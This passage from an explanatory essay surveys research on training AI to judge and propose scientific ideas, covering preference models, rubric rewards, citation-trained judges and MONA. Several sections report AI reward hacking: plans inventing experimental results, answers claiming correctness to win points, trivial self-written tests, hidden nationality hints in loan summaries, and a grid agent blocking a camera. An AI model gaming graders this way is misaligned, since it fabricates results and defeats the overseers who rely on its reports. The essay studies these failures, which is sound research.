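where x₁ to x₆ are the differences and w₁ to w₆ are weights. It predicts that the researcher will prefer A if U is above zero. The special rules cover cases where a fixed weight is too simple, for example when someone values novelty only in certain kinds of project. The 15 comparisons change the weights and can add personal rules.

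The system learned its general model from hindsight labels. To produce them, three AI models looked at what had happened after each proposal, including the finished paper, citations and follow-up work, and voted on which direction had been better. Where the system disagreed with the vote, a teacher model with access to the same evidence looked for the cause and proposed changes to the system's rules and notes, leaving the underlying language model unchanged. It also used hindsight to improve the scoring of single proposals. For example, one revised instruction reserved the top novelty score for new basic methods or concepts, because the system had been giving it to new arrangements of old ones. Fan and colleagues rejected revisions that gave away results or failed to improve predictions on other examples.

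The system scored 0.693 on the researchers' held-out pairs. The score is the share of pairs it predicted correctly with the proposals shown in both orders, weighted by the researcher's confidence. The best competing method scored 0.642, and the same language model with the 15 comparisons in its prompt scored 0.479.

Fitting the model to each researcher contributed surprisingly little to this success. The general model scored 0.680 without data on a researcher's choices, and adding the personal comparisons gave about one more correct prediction per 70 pairs. Hindsight training also added little, since a version that skipped it but still learned from the 15 comparisons scored 0.670. The large advantage over prompting seems to come mainly from scoring the criteria separately and fitting explicit weights to them.

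The researchers' tastes did differ, however. Two of them judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five. Adjusting the system to each person raised its correct predictions from four to eight for one and lowered them from seven to six for the other. There may be no single standard for a learner to recover on pairs like these, contrary to the assumption behind the noise calculation.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, used far more feedback and trained the models themselves. They collected 400 requests for research ideas and had AI models write five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers and three AI models then rated all 2,000 ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict each rater's ratings, holding back 80 requests for testing.

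The reward models trained on the two PhD researchers' own ratings ordered pairs of ideas correctly 77% and 80% of the time. Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep, so these figures may be slightly too high. They can't be compared directly with the TASTE scores because the ideas and raters were different. But they show that a model can learn a researcher's preferences from ratings and apply them to ideas for new requests without seeing any ideas carried out.

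A reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings also predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time. Models trained on the AI raters' scores predicted the PhD researchers' preferences much less accurately, between 46% and 67% of the time. Most of what the two human-trained models learned was therefore common to both researchers, while the AI raters shared less of it. The gap may be partly due to a difference in inputs, since the models trained on AI ratings were also given a literature review.

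Gu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with each reward model's scores to train a small language model to propose ideas. The small model wrote eight ideas for each request. Before scoring, another model rewrote the ideas in neutral language so that boastful wording could not raise the score. A separate quality judge deducted points for false claims about earlier work, lack of novelty and other faults.

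Finally, the researchers compared the new ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. One preferred the personalised model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. That is 36 of 60 in total, and choosing at random would give a total at least that high about one time in thirteen. The three AI raters also preferred their own personalised models' ideas, in 57% to 68% of 76 comparisons each. The evidence that the method can generate ideas to a human researcher's taste is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can predict that taste. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment can't show whether the preferred ones would have worked better.

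### Can a learner surpass the expert?

If training rewards a learner only for matching an expert, the learner is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the expert. Under the earlier assumptions, a judge who always picked the better proposal would score only about 87% on TASTE, because the other 13% of the labels are wrong. Imitation therefore seems to limit the learner to the expert's level of ability.

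A model that imitates experts inherits their consistent errors but can avoid their random ones, which is why Goldberg's models could beat the clinicians they imitated. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in chess. A model trained only to imitate recorded games sometimes played better than every player in its data. It did so when it chose the moves to which it assigned the highest probability, instead of picking moves in proportion to their probabilities. Different players make different blunders, so the most likely move is often not a blunder.

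In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on what 100 simulated experts had written about invented facts. Each expert was right about a given fact only 20% of the time, but the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common. A choice between two proposals has only one wrong answer, so errors can't spread out in this way, and majority voting improves such choices only if each expert is right more than half the time.

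Even when experts share misconceptions, a model can outperform all of them if each writes mostly about what they know best. Abreu and colleagues found that this worked with enough simulated experts, even though each knew no more than a tenth of the facts. TASTE's confidence filter relies on a similar idea. But this approach helps only if someone has the relevant knowledge. If every researcher expects the compression project to work because they have all seen the same promising small-scale results, a model trained on their opinions will probably predict that it will work too.

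Training on expert opinion might also suppress good ideas that experts have overlooked, though the loss seems small so far. Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI-written proposals alongside published papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper fared worst. But the reviewers were experts themselves, so they might have undervalued a good idea for the same reasons that nobody had published it.

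### Situations the expert never met

The other limit of imitation is that an expert's judgements cover only situations the expert has seen, and a learner acting on its own judgement will soon encounter others. Suppose an AI system learns from the decisions of a researcher who always tests compression methods on medium-sized models in the second week. If the system skips that test once, it may reach the sixth week with a polished result and no evidence of whether it scales. The researcher's record contains no such situation, so the system has no example of how to recover.

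Training against a reward model creates the same problem, because the learner can find ideas that score well but are unlike anything the expert rated. Gu and colleagues tested this by removing the quality judge from one of their systems, leaving only the reward model's taste score and basic checks on format and length. The AI rater whose taste the system was meant to match preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. When they removed the taste score instead, the rater preferred the full version in only 51. The reward model could predict the rater's preferences among ordinary ideas, but was unreliable on its own when another model was trained to maximise its score.

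One reply is that a learner can combine what different experts know. If one simulated expert knows a person's employer and another knows the employer's city, a model trained on both might name the city where the person works, although neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when learning the separate facts and combining them is simpler than memorising every answer. A research system might combine one expert's knowledge of compression with another's knowledge of hardware to judge a project that neither could judge alone.

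A more direct remedy is to let the system make its own choices, show the expert where they led, and train on the expert's advice about what to do next. For the polished result in the sixth week, that would take the researcher a few minutes. New ratings can likewise correct a reward model that has started to reward bad ideas. This works as long as the expert's judgement is still good in the new situation. If the expert hasn't seen any results in the field either, the extra advice only gives the learner more guesses to imitate.

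## Grading research plans before they are carried out

When an expert chooses between two proposals, a learner can see which one the expert preferred, but not what was wrong with the other. A mentor who reads a student's plan usually says more, for example that it lacks a control or couldn't distinguish between two explanations. AI developers can turn this kind of criticism into a training signal with a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading a plan. A model writes a plan, a grader checks it against each criterion, and the share of criteria the plan meets becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. The model can learn from the grade at once because nobody has to run an experiment.

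### Rubrics taken from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model by grading its research plans before execution. The idea came from scientific apprenticeships, in which an adviser sets a goal and criticises the student's plan before the student carries it out. They left judgements of novelty and value to human researchers, so the model always received a goal and only had to plan how to reach it. The training therefore provides little evidence about choosing problems, but it does cover choosing methods and experiments.

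Goel and colleagues used a language model to extract research goals and grading rubrics from papers, because experts could not easily have written rubrics for thousands of goals. For each of up to three new ideas in a paper, the model wrote a research goal based on the problem the idea addressed, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a summary of the paper's solution. A second model cut each list to ten criteria and kept the best of these examples from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning alone.

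One test goal came from a paper on software documentation. Language models can use external tools, such as search engines, but the instructions for these tools are often incomplete or wrong. The goal was to design a system that corrects the instructions automatically by learning from how models use the tools. Five of the ten criteria restated requirements in the goal, such as full automation, and the other five covered things the goal did not mention. The sixth, for example, required the system to learn by trial and error, as a person does with an unfamiliar tool.

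Before training, the model proposed recording how other models used the tools and looking for failures. Three AI graders all failed this plan on the sixth criterion because the system never tried the tools itself. This is a real drawback, since the system would never correct the instructions for a feature so badly documented that no model uses it. After training, the model proposed having a small language model invent uses for each tool, try them and record what happened, and all three graders passed this plan on that criterion. Both plans failed the seventh criterion, which asked for a way to make sure the trials were varied.

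During training, the grader was an unchanged copy of the original model. It could grade plans better than it could write them because it saw the rubric and the summary of the authors' solution, while the model being trained saw only the goal. The grader first listed the plan's weaknesses. Then, for each criterion, it noted whether the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general rules, such as those against vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. A criterion counted as met only if the grader found no violation. The reward was

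reward = criteria met / total criteria − penalty

where the penalty applied to plans that exceeded 750 words or ignored the required format. Without a limit, the model could have collected more points simply by writing more.

This formula counts every criterion equally. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a more general version:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

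Each c is 1 if the answer meets the corresponding criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is that criterion's weight. A missing control could therefore lower a plan's score more than a minor omission would.

For each goal, the model wrote eight plans, and the training method compared their rewards. If the eight plans met four criteria on average, a plan that met six became more likely and one that met two became less likely. Goel and colleagues stopped after 100 training steps. If each step covered 64 goals, as their settings suggest, the model learned from grades on about 51,000 plans, which one researcher would need about 17,000 years to carry out at four months each.

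Goel and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate summaries of the authors' solutions. The share of criteria its plans met fell from 12% to 3%, whereas training with rubrics raised it to 30%. The imitating model picked up the style of the summaries but began to ignore even explicit requirements. But this was a poor test of learning from experts, because the summaries were vague and themselves met only 24% of the criteria.

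### What experts thought of the plans

To check the results, Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The advantage varied by question:

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
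|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The three experts unanimously preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. This adds little to the 70% figure. If each judgement independently had a 70% chance of favouring the trained model, there would be about 34 unanimous wins and three unanimous losses. So the experts seem to have agreed that training helped overall, but not about which plans it improved.

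The model therefore learned to design sounder investigations, with more of the checks a careful researcher would want, without seeing the result of any plan it wrote. That is part of tactical taste, but the low feasibility score suggests that the model did not learn to decide which checks to skip. In the second week of the compression project, the researcher has time for only one of two experiments, but a plan that includes both could get full marks on a rubric. The rule against unnecessary cost should discourage this, but the grader applied it badly. As training went on, the grader's efficiency ratings for the plans rose, while a stronger model's ratings fell.

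### Transfer to other fields

Goel and colleagues trained two more versions of the model, one on medical papers and one on preprints from eight quantitative fields. They had no human experts for these fields, so three stronger AI models graded the plans against the rubrics. The medical version scored 15% higher than the untrained model on machine-learning goals and 17.5% higher on goals from the preprints, where it also outscored the version trained on preprints.

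Medical papers can't have taught the model much about which machine-learning methods work. It more likely learned general habits, such as giving details and looking for flaws. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training may have mostly brought out planning abilities the model already had. If taste is specific to a field, as Sourbut argues, easy transfer between fields is a sign that the model learned something more general than taste.

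The evidence from outside machine learning is also less consistent than the rubric scores suggest. One of the three graders, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, scored the medical version higher than the untrained model on medical goals (43.5% of criteria met against 38.8%). But when it chose the better of the two models' plans directly, it chose the medical version's only 28.5% of the time, while the other two graders did so 61% and 69% of the time. Claude's choices may have been wrong, since on machine-learning goals they matched the experts' majority only half the time, but there is no way to tell without medical experts.

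### Learning to please the grader

A model can raise its score by writing better plans or by exploiting the grader's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as

score = quality + bias + noise

where bias includes a grader's liking for long or self-confident answers. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term while quality stays the same or falls. Grading more plans gives the model more chances to discover the bias.

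Goel and colleagues saw this happen after about 120 training steps. The training grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's stopped rising. On the documentation goal, Claude found that the model's plan met three criteria at step 40 and six at step 100, but only two at step 180 and one at step 260. The later plans included results from experiments nobody had run. In one, the proposed system had supposedly corrected 89% of the flaws in a test, against 41% for a simpler method. The training grader may have counted these invented results as useful detail.

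Goel and colleagues avoided the problem by stopping at step 100, while the stronger grader's scores for the plans were still rising. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to check with, so they would need human experts.

Similar problems occur when developers use rubrics to train models on other tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier observations of models writing long evaluations of their own work to fool graders. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that gained points by claiming to be correct. Regrading with instructions not to reward such claims cut the mean score from 0.83 to 0.42. At one stage of training, for 41% of the prompts, all eight of the model's answers received full marks. The model could then learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts, because training depends on differences in score among the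 eight answers.

Even a grader that nobody can fool is limited by its rubric. As *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, if a rubric omits an essential criterion, an answer can violate it without losing any reward. A rubric for the compression project that did not mention larger models would give full marks to a plan that tested only small ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. The method raised scores from an independent grader by up to 7% on a test of research questions, and worked best with 30% to 50% of the criteria removed. However, it does not add criteria missing from the original rubric.

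### Approving each step

Projects with several steps create another way to cheat, because an early decision can make a later reward easier to earn. For example, a researcher who chooses which models to test compression on also decides how hard the final test will be. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind proposal mentioned earlier, is meant to remove the incentive to do this.

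Suppose a project has three steps with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose a first step that maximises the expected value of

s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later scores count. Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

s₁ = r₁ + a₁

where r₁ is any immediate reward and a₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step will help the rest of the project. Training treats the second and third steps in the same way. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

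In the compression project, an AI system might first choose which models to test on, then tune the method, and finally report the savings. Imagine that it receives these scores:

| Step | Small models only | Medium-sized models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the test models | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2. Tune the method | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Report the savings | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.5 |

With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the small models because the impressive savings at the end make up for the poor first step. MONA favours the medium-sized models because it compares only the first-step scores, which are 0.3 for small models and 0.8 for medium-sized ones. The overseer needs to see that medium-sized models would be more informative, but doesn't need to realise that testing only small models is a way to cheat.

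Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, none of which was real research. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on hidden tests.

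The second task was to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, but with MONA it did not.

The third task was a simple grid world in which an agent had to push a block into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block a camera to collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent did not. Farquhar and colleagues also added errors to the approval scores. With large errors, the agent had to learn from rewards a few steps ahead to do the task well, but it could still do so without cheating. This suggests that an overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect, although judging moves on a small grid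 is far easier than judging research. The other two tasks, which used language models, had only two steps each.

MONA works only if the overseer's approval does not depend on what happens after the step. When Farquhar and colleagues instead scored each loan summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the hints about nationality came back. The overseer may still use the results of earlier projects and take a long time to decide. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from a prediction market or a research team.

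A system trained this way could surpass its overseer at planning, because it is easier to recognise a good step than to think of one. But it could not learn the value of a step whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder and which MONA would make difficult or impossible to learn. MONA also can't stop a system from fooling the overseer within a single step. A research plan that receives one grade is a single step, so MONA would not have prevented the invented results in the documentation plans.

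### Good plans for ideas that fail

Even if the grader is right about a plan, the idea behind it may not work. A compression plan with suitable comparisons and an early test on medium-sized models would deserve a high grade even though the savings would disappear, because it would reveal the problem in the second week instead of the fourth month. But the learner would not find out from the grade that the forecasting project might have been a better choice. Goel and colleagues did not carry out any of the plans, so the 73.4% preference on outcomes reflects only what experts expected to happen.

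One reply is that rubrics taken from finished papers already contain some information about outcomes, because the model that wrote the criteria had read the whole paper, including the results. The documentation paper, for example, may have used trial and error because it worked better than the alternatives. A criterion that requires trial and error would pass this lesson on to a model that has never run the experiment, and that model would be learning indirectly from the results of other people's projects.

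There is some evidence that details from the papers help. Goel and colleagues trained one version of their smaller model using only the seven general rules, and another using the paper-specific rubrics as well. The first version's plans met 21% of the criteria, and the second's met 30%. That comparison favors the second version because the criteria also came from papers, but AI judges that did not see the rubrics still preferred its plans 63% of the time. Gunjal and colleagues found that models scored 35.9% on a test of health conversations when the rubrics used in training drew on reference answers, and 32.0% when they did not.

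Neither experiment separates what researchers knew at the start from what they learned from their results. A better test would train one planner with rubrics written from researchers' original proposals and another with rubrics written from the papers that followed. If the second planner did better, that would be evidence that the results had added useful information to the rubrics.

Rubrics from papers also capture only part of what can be learned from results. Goel and colleagues excluded criteria about results, because nobody can know the results when writing a plan. Experts rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan, so some of the rest may have penalised plans for taking a different approach from the paper's. A larger gap is that failures like the compression project rarely become papers, so they rarely yield rubrics that could help the next researcher avoid the same mistakes.

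## Learning from citation records

A rubric can show a learner whether a plan is sound, but not whether the project was worth doing. Citation counts provide some evidence of a project's worth because researchers often cite work that helped them, and the counts already exist for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong and colleagues (2026) used them to train the models Scientific Judge and Scientific Thinker.

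Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact. Judging means telling which of two papers will have more impact, and proposing means thinking of ideas that will have a lot of it. They equate a paper's impact with the citations one would expect it to collect over all future time:

I = E[c₁] + E[c₂] + E[c₃] + …

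where cₜ is the number of citations in period t and E[cₜ] is its expected value. If researchers never stop citing a paper, this sum can be infinite, so Tong and colleagues compare two papers by the difference between their running totals. The definition covers much of strategic taste. It leaves out choosing the next experiment and dropping a dead end, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that taste may include more than they measured.

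### Training a judge on pairs of papers

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and researchers cite more in some fields than in others. To make fairer comparisons, Tong and colleagues took 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024 on arXiv, an online archive of preprints, and paired papers from the same narrow subject and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. For example, they would keep a pair with 20 and 12 citations but not one with 100 and 80. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

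For each pair, the model read the titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasoned in writing, and answered A or B. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more-cited paper and 0 for choosing the other. Nobody graded the reasoning, so the model could use any pattern that predicted citations, whether an important problem or a fashionable word in the title.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half the larger total, a wider gap than in training. Language models often choose whichever option comes first, so the model judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and scored only if it was right both times. Guessing independently each time would score ½ × ½ = 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards,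 so it must have improved partly by learning to give the same answer in both orders.

The table gives results for a larger model, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Main test, after training on computer science only | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
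| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, which is too small to show which model is better.

Part of the larger model's 13-point gain could also come from greater consistency. If a model is right in both orders on a share s of pairs, its accuracy when each order is scored separately is between s and (1 + s)/2. This range is 70% to 85% before training and 83% to 91% after it, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

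The 2025 papers were published after the release of the original model, so it can't have memorised them. Training still raised the score on these papers from 69.6% to 81.4%. But Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, when the papers were between seven and eleven months old. The test therefore measures how well the judge predicts early reception, although the definition of taste refers to long-term impact.

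Training on computer science alone helped most in computer science (9.3 points), but it also helped in physics (6.5) and mathematics (3.4). Like the planner trained on medical papers, the model probably learned something general, such as the signs of a paper that others will use or of one that is well presented.

The high score on reviewers' ratings comes from easy cases. Tong and colleagues compared submissions from the top and bottom tenth of the ratings, after removing those whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence. The median gap in ratings was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

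They also checked whether the judge was just recognising well-known authors or popular subjects. In 541 pairs, the same computer scientist had written both papers, on the same subject and in the same quarter. In another 245, the two titles and abstracts were close in meaning. Training still improved the scores by 8 to 12 points, so these simple cues don't explain everything the judge learned. But the papers in a pair could still differ in how fashionable they were, for example if only one used a newly popular technique.

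### Judging ideas without their results

An abstract usually reports what the researchers found. The compression project's abstract might mention whether the savings held up on large models, which the researcher could not know on the first day. A judge that reads abstracts may therefore be good at recognising important results without being good at choosing projects.

*TastyBench* (2025), a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, came closer to the researcher's position. Its developers took 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, each with at least 20 citations. They ranked the papers by citation velocity, the slope b in

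citations after t months = a + bt

fitted over the first 15 months. A language model summarised each paper's core idea without its results. Other models then chose between the ideas in pairs, and the developers turned these choices into a ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the true ranking poorly. It made no difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue, which would gain citations fastest, or which had gained them fastest. Longer technical summaries hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking only when the model read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

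The developers concluded only that these models do not have superhuman taste. An experienced researcher might have done no better, and when a reader suggested testing human researchers first, the developers agreed that the lack of a human comparison was a key weakness. They also consider citation velocity a flawed measure.

The models' lack of citation training can't fully explain why they did so much worse than Scientific Judge, since GPT-5.4 Thinking had no such training either. Besides the missing results, TastyBench had a narrower range of papers. All 38 were fairly successful and came from one small area, whereas Tong and colleagues could pair a successful paper with one that hardly anyone cited.

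Human reviewers also struggle when papers span a narrow range of quality. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2014 and found that reviewers' scores were related to later citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives the correlation for accepted papers as 0.051 and suggests that the restricted range is the likely reason.

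In *SciImpact*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of papers in which both had at least ten citations and one had at least twice as many as the other. Their best model, trained partly on such pairs, was right 69.9% of the time. Tong and colleagues reached 77.3% with a model of the same size and family, even though it had to be right with the papers shown in either order. A researcher choosing between the compression, data and forecasting projects has already discarded the hopeless ideas, so 69.9% is probably a better guide to how much such a model would help.

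TastyBench was also too small to detect a modest ability. With 38 papers, the margin of error on a weak correlation is about 0.33 either way. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) compared citation predictions made from the titles and abstracts of 62,555 papers from early 2024. GPT-4o, which was not trained on citations, made predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.336 with citations over the next two years. A correlation of that size could easily go unnoticed in TastyBench. Li and Jacobson's own predictor, a small network trained on earlier citation records, reached 0.581, so the records contain information that GPT-4o was not using.

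A paper's idea can help predict its citations even without the results. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) extracted a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer-science papers, leaving out the results. They trained a reward model to sort the ideas into five bands by citations per year. The model chose the right band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and roughly 20% for guessing.

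Kale and colleagues criticise Tong and colleagues for comparing papers with different goals, since a judge can then score well by recognising popular topics. Their own method doesn't fully avoid this problem. Each paper supplied one goal and one idea, so their reward model could also score well by learning which goals attract citations. To learn which idea is best for a given goal, the model would need several ideas for that goal, each with its own citation record.

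### Proposing ideas for the judge

Tong and colleagues next used a 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge to train Scientific Thinker. The Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. New ideas have no citation counts to use as a reward, so the Thinker writes several for the same paper and the judge compares them in pairs. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins.

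Suppose the starting paper describes a way to compress language models, and the Thinker proposes four follow-ups. The judge's choices might give these rewards:

| Idea | Preferred to | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A. A compression method for every kind of model | B, C and D | 3/3 = 1 |
| B. A standard test for comparing compression methods | C and D | 2/3 |
| C. A way to predict savings on large models from small ones | D | 1/3 |
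| D. An explanation of why savings shrink as models grow | none | 0 |

The average is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner. Training makes ideas A and B more likely and C and D less likely. If all four ideas were bad, the best would still receive the full reward. The judge can also rank the ideas wrongly. After four months on the compression project, the researcher might wish someone had worked on C or D first.

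To evaluate the Thinker, Tong and colleagues had it and the model it was trained from propose ideas for the same 200 papers. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which idea would gain more citations. The 30-billion-parameter Thinker won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% on another 200 papers published after those used in training.

But most of this improvement did not depend on citations. Tong and colleagues trained another version using an ordinary language model as the judge, the same model they had built Scientific Judge from. This version won 73.0% of its comparisons with the original model, 23 points more than the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Using Scientific Judge instead added only 8.5 points. On the later papers, the ordinary judge produced a gain of 20.5 points and Scientific Judge added 12.5. Citation training therefore accounts for between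 a quarter and two-fifths of the gain.

An ordinary language model may work so well as a judge because it favors the same ideas as the language models used for evaluation. Li and Jacobson found signs of this when they had a model write 32 ideas at a time by combining an influential older paper with a promising new one. In one version, their citation predictor selected the new papers and the best idea, and in another, a language model did both. In a blind comparison, GPT-5.4 preferred the language model's selections 62% of the time and the citation predictor's 22%, with the rest tied. It preferred the predictor's selections to unselected ideas by only 48% to 36%, rating them higher for significance but about the same for novelty and technical soundness.

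Either GPT-5.4 detected faults that a citation predictor misses, or the two language models have similar preferences. Only the ideas' later history could settle this. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tried to approximate such a history for 200 AI research ideas proposed by a model, half after reading papers published before June 2023 and half without reading any. Jiang then scored the ideas by the citations and conference acceptance of similar papers from the following 30 months. Ideas based on reading averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119. A language-model judge gave the two groups almost equal overall ratings, but gave higher impact ratings to the ideas produced without reading. Among the ideas based on reading, those with higher impact ratings tended to have slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.23).

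Jiang's score has its own bias toward ideas that resemble what other people went on to do, and an original idea that nobody pursued gets zero. The model that wrote the ideas was also trained on data up to December 2023, which may have included some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the Thinker's 81.5%.

Tong and colleagues defend their evaluation by noting that the same three-model vote picked the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But real abstracts describe finished work, while a model can claim any result in an invented one. Kale and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas. One of its proposals, for detecting attempts to fool face recognition, claimed state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, though nobody had built the method. Judge models differ widely in how they rate such ideas. GPT-4.1 rated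 82% of that model's ideas impactful compared with the ideas in the original papers, while GPT-5.1 rated only 20% impactful. Both scored the trained model well above the untrained one, so training did produce ideas that language models rate more highly.

Nobody carried out the Thinker's ideas either, and judges' approval of an idea doesn't show that it would succeed in practice. There is therefore considerably better evidence that a model can learn to judge papers from citation records than that it can learn to propose good research from them.

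### Fruitfulness or popularity

A fruitful project gives other researchers something they can use. Citations are a natural measure of this because researchers normally cite the methods they adopt and the results they build on. TastyBench uses citation velocity because it favours work that removes an obstacle for a whole field. Scientific Judge improved at choosing between two papers by the same author and at predicting conference reviewers' scores, which suggests that citations reflect more than fame.

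Other kinds of recognition also seem to have something in common with citations. Zhu and colleagues trained models to predict seven kinds of impact, including awards, references in patents and software downloads. A model trained on all seven was right 68.5% of the time on average, while models trained on one kind each averaged 63.2%. Work might well succeed on several of these measures because it is useful, or because it is famous.

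Popularity probably matters a lot when models learn from citations. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) found that the features inside a language model that help predict citations include whether a paper is a survey, whether it uses topical keywords, and how much specialist jargon it contains. The first two affect how easily people find a paper. Scientific Judge also became better at predicting online attention, which measures how much people talk about a paper rather than its quality.

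A document's popularity can also bring it more citations. *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery* (2017) reports that already popular documents were more likely to gain a new citation than less popular ones that researchers had encountered equally often. The popular documents may have been better, or researchers may have copied each other's citations. Copying could turn a small early lead into a large one even between documents of equal quality.

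Even without copying, citations depend on the size of a paper's audience. Suppose 200 groups work on compression and one in ten finds a new paper useful, while ten groups work on forecasting failed training runs and nine in ten find another paper useful. The compression paper gets 20 citations and the forecasting paper gets nine. If both papers fell under the same subject heading, they could be used as a training pair, with the compression paper labeled as the better one. A model trained on many such pairs would direct researchers to crowded areas. That might help someone who wants citations, but in a crowded area somebody else would probably have made the discovery soon.

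Counting citations early creates another bias, against papers whose value takes time to emerge. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes several studies in which measures of impact changed little with how long researchers counted citations, so early counts are a reasonable guide for most papers. However, *Is scientific literature subject to a sell-by-date?* (2009) compared papers with different citation histories and found that, over only three years, papers whose citations rose quickly and then faded scored highest, while papers with delayed recognition scored lowest. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) argues that some papers are too novel for people to recognise their importance immediately. A model trained on early citations would learn to avoid the directions for which strategic taste is most valuable.

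According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), groups of academics who try to define research quality usually focus on rigour, originality and significance, and tend to avoid citations. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) call citation forecasts "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check the count later, but the count is an imperfect sign of whether the idea was good.

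Scientific Judge has probably learned something about both popularity and usefulness. The controls for author and topic make pure popularity an unlikely explanation, but none of the tests compared popular papers with useful ones. A test could, for example, pair a much-cited method that later failed when others tried it with a little-cited one that worked. Until someone runs such a test, the safest description is that the judge predicts what a research community will take up. A researcher with good strategic taste needs that ability, but also needs to notice when the community is wrong. Zhu and colleagues warn that if funders relied on such predictions, researchers might choose topics that the model rates highly, which would make citations an even worse guide.

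### Results of other people's projects

If Scientific Judge's ability counts as even part of strategic taste, the strong claim is false for that part, because the model learned entirely from other people's projects.

Other people still had to do the research behind the citation records. If each of the 2.1 million papers in the original pool took one person four months, the pool represents 700,000 person-years of research. Readers then needed months or years to decide which papers to cite. The experiment is therefore no evidence that anyone could learn taste in a world without long projects.

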